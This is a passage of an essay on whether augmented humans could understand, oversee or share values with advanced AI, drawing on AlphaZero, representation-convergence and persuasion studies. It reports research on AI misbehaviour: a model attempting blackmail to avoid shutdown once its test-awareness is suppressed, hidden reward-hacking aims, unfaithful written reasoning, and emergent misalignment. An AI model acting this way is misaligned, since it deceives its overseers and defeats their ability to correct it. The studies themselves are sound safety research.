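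They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the two. If *z⁺* is the activity along the chosen line and *z⁻* the activity along a rejected one, they looked for the simplest vector *v* that satisfied

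*v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ* at every step *t*

where "simplest" means having the smallest sum of absolute values, so that most of its entries are zero. A vector like this stands for something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of than the alternatives. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way.

Many of the vectors captured ideas that humans already knew or that applied to only one position. To filter these out, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating each concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

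The grandmasters studied 13 of the surviving concepts between them, three or four each. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The players received no names or descriptions of the concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
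|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Overall, after seeing only a few examples of each concept, they went from matching AlphaZero a quarter of the time to nearly half the time. This is a real gain in predictive understanding, achieved without augmentation.

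But the study had only four players and no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. They did include a comparison for the machine student, which improved much less when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The evidence that particular concepts were learned is therefore stronger for the machine than for the humans. The researchers had also discarded any concepts the machine student couldn't learn, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught.

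The players' mechanistic understanding is harder to judge. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour was worth the time because the pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The researchers could explain this tactic once they had AlphaZero's analysis, but they had more trouble saying what it had in common with other positions that the network grouped under the same concept. The grandmaster who studied that concept went from none out of four to two out of four, so he evidently learned something that neither he nor the researchers could fully put into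 words.

The study also doesn't show how much the players' ability mattered, because Schut and colleagues didn't test any weaker players. They chose world-class players because they suspected that only experts at the edge of human knowledge could learn these ideas. If they were right, premise 1 is partly true, since a learner may need to be near the system's level even if they don't have to reach it.

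In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. After AlphaGo beat the best human players in 2016 and 2017, professionals played better and made more moves that nobody had tried before. Some of the improvement may come from memorised openings, and the data can't show how well the professionals understood why the new moves worked. But they improved with the same kind of brain as the previous generation.

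### Similarity instead of ability

Parents of ordinary intelligence often understand a brilliant child quite well, because the child is like them in most other ways. Perhaps Ana needs to resemble the AI to understand it, whether or not she can match its abilities.

Machines can apparently come to resemble humans without anyone planning it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts are represented inside AlphaZero, although nobody had put them there. Self-play led the program to some of the same ideas human players had reached over centuries, presumably because those ideas help win games.

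*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes that as AI models improve, their representations (the patterns of internal activity they produce for given inputs) become more alike, even between models that work with different kinds of data. The proposed explanation is that the models are all approximating the same underlying reality.

Huh and colleagues used a thousand captioned pictures to test whether language models and vision models represent the same items as similar. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They then did the same for the captions with a language model and measured the share of items that appeared on both lists. Chance would give a score of about 0.01, and perfect agreement would give 1. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the best score was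 only about 0.16, and the researchers left open whether that counts as strong or weak agreement.

Later researchers have argued about what such scores mean. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making a model deeper or wider can by itself raise its similarity scores. When they corrected for this, using shuffled data to measure the scores chance would produce, most of the apparent convergence in the overall pattern of representations disappeared. Different models still tended to place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances. Two musicians might similarly agree that the viola is the instrument most like a violin but disagree about how alike they are.

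The correction is now in dispute as well. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the overall convergence may have vanished because of how the correction treats the highest score among a model's many layers, so whether models converge overall remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and extends it to the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging towards. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the more basic complaint that nobody can say whether the hypothesis is true until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences they will ignore. A loose enough standard makes almost any two models match on a small sample, and models of different sizes may be unable to meet a strict one.

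Good models often seem to represent the same things as similar. This would help Ana with mechanistic understanding, since she could expect to find some familiar concepts inside the machine. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns against inferring from this that the models have all converged on a single underlying reality, because some of the similarity may come from accidental correlations.

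Even complete agreement between how a human and a machine represent things would show very little about whether they share goals. Two chess grandmasters playing each other represent the position in almost the same way, but each is trying to beat the other.

### What happens when the concepts run out

Ana will also meet things in the machine that no human has a concept for. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* shows how that gap could affect her ability to instruct it. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' wishes, and writes seven short memoirs by humans living under different versions of the arrangement. The humans obey in every version, so nothing goes wrong through rebellion.

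In one memoir, the humans do jobs that ants can understand, like building bridges and spearing anteaters. A disease then kills the colonies, and the humans don't know what to do because nobody asked them to study disease. In another, the humans are rewarded by the satisfaction of killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them next to the ants, and then kill them. The ants couldn't have forbidden this because they have no concept of a farm.

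More cautious arrangements avoid the farms but waste most of what humans could offer. Humans who are only allowed to give advice can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection to them. Humans who are only allowed to act in ways ants would recognise can steer an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal drug. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. It spends its time on questions such as whether an ant would like to travel near the speed of light, and Conitzer doubts that such questions have an answer.

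This supports premise 1 for some purposes. A person with no concept of an option can't ask for it, forbid it or understand an explanation of it, and goodwill on the AI's part doesn't fix that. But Conitzer sets aside what he calls "cyborgs" and "biohacking", so his argument applies to people whose brains stay roughly as they are. Augmentation is one of the few proposals that might close the gap in concepts, just as an ant that understood infection could ask for the drug.

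Whether humans are in the ants' position depends on whether some important ideas lie permanently beyond an ordinary human brain. If a talented person could learn any single thing a superintelligence knows, given enough years and patient teaching, augmentation would only save time. Conitzer doubts that a person could, and notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics a century after its discovery. They can calculate with it extremely well, however, so it is a better example of missing intuition than of missing predictive or mechanistic understanding. If he is right and the gap is wide, people augmented enough to close half of it would still be like ants that understand infection but not spaceflight, able to ask for the drug but perhaps unable to forbid the next anteater farm.

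### Reading a model's mind in 2026

People who study AI systems can examine more than their behaviour, because many language models write out their reasoning before answering, in text that any reader can follow. But the written reasoning may leave things out. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, put hints to the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1.

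Interpretability researchers try to overcome this by examining a model's internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The method measures how small changes in a model's activity at a given layer affect the words the model produces then or later, and averages these effects over a thousand texts. Applying the lens to the model's activity at one moment produces a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to say, including many it never says.

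In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the lens listed words such as "leverage", "blackmail" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". Without intervention, the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to words such as "fake", the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 per cent to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on noticing the test.

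The lens also worked on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had a hidden aim of scoring well in training by exploiting known biases in the scoring system. When someone asked it for 17 times 23, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the list, but they never appeared for a similar model without the hidden aim. An ordinary person can read that list and become suspicious. This is good evidence against premise 1, at least as it applies to noticing that something is wrong.

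It is much weaker evidence that anyone understands the whole system. The J-lens can name only concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them, and some lists make no sense to anyone. Well-practised behaviour can also bypass the activity the lens reads, much as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that watching this activity is enough to catch a misaligned model.

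A more intelligent reader would face the same limits, because she would be reading the same list of words. Ana might notice a pattern across ten thousand lists that others had missed. But if an idea had no word, like the one the grandmaster half-learned from AlphaZero, she wouldn't recognise it on the list. She would do more good by designing a better instrument, and to do that she would also need to know when her own theory of the machine was wrong.

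Gurnee and colleagues also describe differences between language models and people that extra intelligence wouldn't remove. A language model can look back at its internal activity from any earlier point in a long text, while a person's working memory fades within seconds. The activity that the lens reads is present even before developers train the model to act as an assistant, when it doesn't seem to favour any particular character's point of view. Understanding a model from the inside may therefore be difficult, because the model may not have started with a single point of view. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

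### Understanding without agreeing

During the Second World War, Hanns Scharff questioned captured American fighter pilots for the German air force. He learned all he could about their squadrons, took them for walks and chatted as though he already knew everything worth knowing. By the usual account, he once wanted to know why American tracer bullets sometimes changed to white. He remarked to a pilot that the Americans must be short of chemicals. The pilot corrected him and explained that the white tracers warned pilots they were running out of ammunition.

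Scharff understood these men well enough to know that a proud pilot would rather correct a mistake than leave it standing. He liked many of them, and some became his friends after the war, but during the war he passed what they told him to their enemies.

Ana's understanding of the theorem-proving system could work the same way. If she knew exactly which problems it would attempt next and why, she could use that knowledge to get it more computers or to choose the best moment to switch it off.

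## Whether greater intelligence would lead humans and AIs to the same values

What Ana wanted would determine whether she gave the system more computers or switched it off. Some philosophers think her augmentation might in turn determine what she wanted, because a capable enough mind can work out what is worth wanting, much as it can work out whether a number is prime. In their view, Ana and the system would each arrive at the right answer and then want the same things.

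Many people seem to take a version of this for granted. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an "unspoken assumption" that AI systems that perform better will also be safer and more moral. Applied to augmentation, the argument for value convergence runs:

1. Some values are correct, and any sufficiently capable reasoner would recognise them.
2. Recognising that a value is correct moves a reasoner to act on it.
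3. Advanced AIs will be sufficiently capable reasoners.
4. Augmented humans will be sufficiently capable reasoners too.
5. So advanced AIs and augmented humans will come to act on the same values.

### Who accepts the premises

Premise 1 combines moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, with the hope that minds can discover those truths. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral truth with mathematics. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who prove the same theorem all get the same result, so if moral truths resemble mathematical ones, they would have a decent chance of agreeing about those too. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) names Derek Parfit and Peter Singer as philosophers who hope that moral insight might come from skill at reasoning about means and ends. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a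 more direct route suggested by David Pearce, who thinks that pain and pleasure themselves reveal what is bad and good. On his view, an AI that examined its own pain would discover the moral facts, though an AI without feelings would need another way to find them.

The best-known defender of premise 2 is Immanuel Kant, who thought that reason alone can move a person to act. The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to prove something similar in 1978. He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being, and so must claim a right to them. Their only basis for this claim is that they act for purposes. Every other agent does too, so to be consistent they must respect everyone's freedom and well-being. Armstrong notes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that András Kornai later proposed this argument as a starting point for machine morality. The weak point is the step from needing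 something to claiming a right to it, since a burglar can need an open window without thinking that anyone owes him one.

David Hume denied premise 2. He thought beliefs help us work out how to get what we want but never motivate us without some desire. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix petrol with tonic because he thinks the petrol is gin. Learning the truth would stop him, but only because he already wants gin and not petrol. On Hume's view, a superintelligence could learn that suffering is bad and do nothing about it.

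The convergence argument needs both moral realism and moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism and 41 per cent favoured internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent of the specialists would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

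### Any intelligence with any goal

The main argument against guaranteed convergence is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A mind could be extremely good at all this and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

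Hume's theory supports the thesis, because it implies that no amount of learning will give the sand-counter a new desire. But Bostrom did not want to rely on Hume. He argued that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, the sand-counter might want to count sand so badly that this desire would override any other motive. It might also be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs, or so unlike us that the words "belief" and "desire" don't describe it.

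Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a forum post, uses this man to defend the view that values converge as intelligence increases. It argues that if he were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is, and that a superintelligence should similarly see that some goals aren't worth pursuing. Bostrom argues that such a man may be irrational without being unintelligent. He could still plan efficiently, for example by booking his operations for Tuesdays.

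Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to become much less capable won't stay capable for long, and a goal that takes twenty years to check would severely limit any agent that had it. He therefore defends a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal that is simple enough to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

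Armstrong then considers what denying this would imply. If no highly capable mind could have the goal of counting sand, a wealthy society that badly wanted to build such a mind would fail even with a million years to try, and it would also be unable to count sand well itself. That is hard to believe, since people would probably count sand very well if a powerful visitor threatened to destroy the Earth unless they did. A critic could reply that these people would count sand only to survive, and that their final goal would not have changed. Armstrong answers that a designer could combine several programs into one AI that could pursue any easily measured goal.

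Current AI systems offer some support for the view that intelligence and values are independent. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward, and training makes a system better at getting it. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. Training made it better at scoring points without giving it the goal of finishing. Dung cites similar cases as evidence that reward and skill are independent, but leaves open whether developers could train the full range of human abilities with such an arbitrary reward.

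### Whether a mind would reconsider its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that a mind with general intelligence could ask what its task is for, which a boat-racing program can't do. They accept the orthogonality thesis for "instrumental intelligence", the skill of reaching given goals, but point out that fears about superintelligence usually concern something like human intelligence, only greater. A person brought up to count sand could reflect on this upbringing and take up something better, and Müller and Cannon ask why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

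Dung answers that the sand-counter could reflect on its goals but might have no motive to change them. If it became a philanthropist, it would count less sand, so by its present standards the change would be a mistake. Olle Häggström also defended the usual case for AI risk against Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021).

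One difficulty for this answer is that people do sometimes revise their goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which we never revise. He also raises the possibility that intelligence and goals are independent in AIs but not in humans. If so, augmentation could make Ana's goals diverge from the system's, because her extra ability would lead her to rethink what she cares about while the system kept pursuing theorems.

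*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a difference. It argues that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic, because the two evolved together in living things and both serve survival and growth. Intelligence and values may well be linked this way in Ana, but the system got its abilities from training, so it need not have a similar link.

Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, offers a reason to expect such a link in machines too. He suggests that learning to notice what matters morally and learning to notice what matters in general may depend on each other. For example, someone who can't tell that a joke has hurt a colleague misses both a fact about her and a reason to apologise. An AI that became good at understanding the world might therefore become morally perceptive by default. That seems plausible, but con artists also notice people's feelings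 and use that knowledge to deceive them.

Dung argues that moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgments motivate action, doesn't rule out a superintelligent con artist and only changes how we describe him. Suppose a machine writes excellent ethics papers, agrees that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. A strict internalist would conclude that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but it would still have killed everyone. Sekatskaya is far more hopeful about shared values, but she also stresses that recognising a duty doesn't force anyone to perform it.

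She puts more hope in AIs that already care about people. You would refuse a pill that made you stop loving babies and perhaps enjoy killing them, even for a large reward and with no risk of punishment, because you still love babies when you decide. An AI able to rewrite itself might keep its concern for humans for the same reason. But the sand-counter would have an equally good reason to refuse a pill that made it kind. Bostrom calls this motive to preserve one's current goals "goal-content integrity".

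### What the thesis leaves open

The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, so we can't use it to predict which ones people will build. The goals AIs end up with depend on how developers train them. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice, and Armstrong treats the thesis mainly as a warning that developers can't rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

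The conclusion that Ana and the system will want different things therefore depends on a further premise about where the system's goals come from. Those goals might have the same source as Ana's. Sekatskaya suggests that moral norms could arise repeatedly because they help agents cooperate, just as wings evolved separately in birds and bats. For instance, any social species would probably need a rule against killing members of its own group. But such a rule doesn't determine who belongs to the group, and AIs that followed it strictly among themselves might not count Ana as a member.

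Convergence might also be bad for humans. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* imagines superintelligences that seek a deeper understanding of the universe, since knowledge helps with nearly any goal, and discover a cosmic purpose in which people don't matter. Even machines designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set humans aside. If Ana understood as much as they did, she might agree with them. Her agreement would mean that the convergence argument was right, but it wouldn't help other people.

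### Wanting the same computers

Two agents can appear to share values because they want the same means. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Almost any plan goes better if the agent survives, keeps its goals, becomes more capable and acquires better technology and more resources. For example, computing power is useful to an agent whether its final goal is to prove theorems, cure diseases or count grains of sand.

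Suppose Ana wants to find a drug for her son's rare muscle disease. The system's only goal is still to prove theorems. The two share a data centre with 10,000 processors. Every 1,000 processors can either test 300 molecules a day for Ana or prove 40 theorems a day for the system.

| Processors for Ana | Processors for the system | Molecules tested a day | Theorems proved a day |
|---|---|---|---|
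| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 400 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |

Ana and the system are in conflict because every processor one gains is one the other loses, not because she objects to theorems or it objects to her son. Making both more intelligent wouldn't help, since each would only get better at finding uses for the other's share.

They could still have a common interest. If they built a second data centre of the same size together and split all 20,000 processors equally, Ana could test 3,000 molecules a day and the system could prove 400 theorems. Each would do as well as with sole use of the first centre. The arrangement would last only while the system needed her. If it could run both centres without her, it could prove 800 theorems a day by shutting her out. Bostrom warns that an agent that behaves well as a means to other goals will stop when it expects to achieve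 more by behaving badly.

If Ana valued only theorems, for their own sake, the quarrel would disappear, because she would give the processors to whichever of them could prove more. This works only if the value they share is about the world rather than about themselves. Kant illustrated this with a promise attributed to King Francis I of France, who said he wanted the same thing as his rival, the Emperor Charles V, when each wanted Milan for himself.

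### Whether AI models' preferences converge

The best-known attempt to measure convergence among AIs is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as gaining some money or saving some lives, and repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They then assigned each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ²*, so that the chance of a model preferring *A* to *B* was

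P(*A* over *B*) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ²_A + σ²_B))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose *A* about 84 per cent of the time. A model that answered at random would give choices that no set of utilities could predict well.

The formula fitted more capable models better, and their preferences were more consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. The researchers then compared each model's list of 500 average utilities with those of the other models. The lists were more alike among models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

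We would expect this agreement if premise 1 were true, but also if the models had learned from much the same text. Their developers used overlapping collections of web pages and similar training methods. Nobody in the study trained equally capable models, each on a different culture's writing, to see whether they still agreed. The models' preferences also don't look much like moral truth. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

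The choices may not be stable enough to count as values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether survey methods reveal lasting cultural preferences in language models. Small changes in how a question was presented often changed the answer, and a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others. The paper also revisited the comparison of lives from different countries. When the model could answer that it had no preference, it usually did, and most of the apparent favouritism disappeared.

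These criticisms count more against particular exchange rates than against the broad trend, since randomness in the answers would normally make models look less alike. But the way researchers ask could also create a shared pattern, if capable models respond to odd questions in the same odd way.

Later work found plenty of disagreement among capable models. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values, such as making money for a business and treating customers fairly. Twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI disagreed significantly in over 70,000 cases. Models from the same developer tended to share priorities. Claude models more often put ethical responsibility first, for example, while Gemini models gave more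 weight to emotional depth. Because the requests were deliberately hard, the count doesn't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. But the differences between developers suggest that a company's training choices still matter at high levels of ability.

### Whether cleverer people are kinder

Humans offer a different test, because people vary in intelligence without all having the same training. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes some optimists' argument that people became less violent and more inclusive as they advanced culturally and intellectually, so superintelligent machines should be benevolent too. But people also became richer over the same period and built courts and police forces, so we can't tell from the trend what intelligence contributed.

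Experiments can isolate the effect of intelligence a little better. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate. Each gains by cheating in any single round, but both do better over time if they cooperate. Garett Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, compared 36 such experiments at American universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100-point rise in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. Universities also differ in other ways, which may explain some of the effect.

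Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) avoided much of that problem in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They sorted volunteers by reasoning test score and had them play games against others with similar scores. Both groups cooperated at about the same rate at first, but cooperation then rose to a very high level among the higher scorers and fell among the lower scorers. The difference disappeared when they made each game likely to end sooner, leaving less future cooperation to protect. The higher scorers seem to have been better at seeing when cooperation would benefit them, as we would expect from instrumental convergence. The results give no sign that they cared more about their partners.

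Studies of generosity, where the giver gets nothing back, have less consistent results. In *Too smart to be selfish?* (2013), Chia-Ching Chen and colleagues had students divide money between themselves and a stranger. Students with higher mathematics scores gave more, but those with higher university grades gave less. *A meta-analytic review of the Dark Triad–intelligence connection* (2013), by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues, pooled 48 samples and found no consistent relationship between general mental ability and narcissism, psychopathy or a willingness to manipulate people. Within the human range, intelligence predicts very little about whether someone is ruthless, but nobody has tested people as capable as Ana would be.

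Recognising a value doesn't reliably change behaviour either. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2014) reports a survey in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked American professors whether regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad. Sixty per cent of ethicists thought it was, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of the non-philosophers, a difference that could be due to chance. A defender of premise 2 can say that the ethicists had some motivation to avoid meat but a stronger desire to eat it. But Ana and the AI would also have other desires, which could outweigh the values they recognised.

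Philosophers spend their careers on these questions and still haven't converged on the answers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards deontology, which bases ethics on duties, while 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, was favoured by 37 per cent, and some chose more than one theory. They also split almost evenly on whether it is permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, with 48 per cent saying it is and 45 per cent saying it is not.

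A comment under the forum post on orthogonality argues from this disagreement. If people are intelligent enough to see moral truths, they should agree about them by now. If they aren't, the truths must be beyond our present ability, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were exactly at the threshold. A realist can answer that some truths are harder to see than others. Nearly all philosophers think that torturing someone for fun is wrong, and mathematicians also disagree about unproved conjectures. But mathematicians have a method that eventually settles many of their disputes, and an augmented philosopher would need something similar to persuade a machine.

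### Values learned from human text

A more modest reason to expect agreement doesn't depend on there being moral truths. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including novels, court judgments and parents' advice to one another. Sekatskaya calls one result "pattern absorption", meaning that an AI picks up the moral habits in its training data. Another commenter on the forum post similarly observed that GPT-4's intelligence and goals weren't independent in practice, because human text had shaped both.

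AI models do seem to pick up some human values from human text. Current models nearly always recommend returning a lost wallet, often for familiar moral reasons. But human text also contains fraud manuals and war propaganda. The philosophers Price and Vold point out that people do terrible things to one another and easily ignore the suffering of strangers, so we would want machines to be better than we are. They think capable machines might find better values, but only if we could first tell them clearly enough what to look for.

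A model can also learn to describe a value without being guided by it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with hidden security flaws and not telling the user. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for instance, that AIs should enslave humans. It did this about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did. A separate model, trained on the same flawed code but in conversations where the user had asked for it for a computer security class, didn't become malicious. The malicious model had been trained on the same novels and parental advice as the original GPT-4o, but a small amount of further training changed how it behaved.

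If human text does give AIs human values, augmentation doesn't cause the agreement. The values would be ordinary ones that people already write about, and Ana would have held most of them before the procedure. Her brother, who never had it, would also agree with the model about the wallet. Augmentation could even reduce the agreement if the procedure, or years of working with the machine, changed what Ana cared about.

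## Whether using or being connected to an AI would change a person's values

Years of working with the theorem-proving system could change what Ana cares about even if neither of them ever discovered a moral truth. She might come round to its priorities the way a regular reader comes round to a newspaper's politics. The argument for this kind of convergence runs:

1. When people rely on an AI to help them think, their views move towards the ones it expresses.
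2. The more closely the AI is involved in their thinking, the further they move.
3. The movement lasts, and it reaches final values as well as opinions.
4. So a person connected closely enough to an AI would come to share its values.

The argument also assumes that the views an AI expresses are its own values. In many of the relevant experiments, researchers told the model which side to take. Someone who picks up an opinion from such a model has moved towards a view chosen by whoever wrote the instructions.

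### Asking an AI

Consulting an AI is the loosest kind of reliance, since people read the answer and then make up their own minds, but their views still tend to move toward the answer. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants who saw an AI-written summary that took a side on one of four disputed topics ended up with attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to that side than participants who saw no summary.

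Advice from an AI can also change people's moral judgements. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, reports that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The researchers showed 767 Americans a piece of this advice before asking for their own judgement. Participants tended to side with the advice, yet 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without it.

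In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A donation is better evidence of influence than a survey answer, but it doesn't necessarily show that the donor's values changed. She may already have cared about the poor and only become convinced that the charity works well.

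An AI can even shift people's judgements without giving any reasons. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked mostly happy or mostly sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3 per cent when it agreed, and their own bias grew as they kept working with it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a similar result for a simulated medical task, in which people kept making a faulty assistant's mistakes after they stopped using it.

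### Letting an AI finish the sentence

A writing assistant makes suggestions earlier, while the person is still working out what to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its suggestions one word at a time. The researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

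People who wrote with an AI assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue, in any given sentence, for the view its suggestions supported. Laziness explains only part of this, since they wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post wrote noticeably more in favour of that view.

Their opinions moved less than their writing. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The average difference was 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the unassisted group to about its 59th percentile. Most people didn't notice the slant. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

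Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions before the task, because stating an opinion might have committed them to it. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, addressed this in a later study by measuring opinions weeks in advance. Their paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), describes two experiments with a total of 2,582 people.

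In the first experiment, with 1,485 participants, people who wrote about standardised testing with AI suggestions that favoured it moved nearly half a point towards that view on a five-point scale (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Others, who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing by themselves, moved less. This is the most direct support for premise 2, because both groups saw the same arguments and only the presentation differed.

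The roughly 30 per cent of users who accepted no suggestions also ended up closer to the assistant's view. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because these users chose to ignore the suggestions and may already have differed from the control group.

The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for convicted felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Opinions again shifted from what they had been weeks earlier, except in the control group. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither made any difference. Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci as very surprised, since similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

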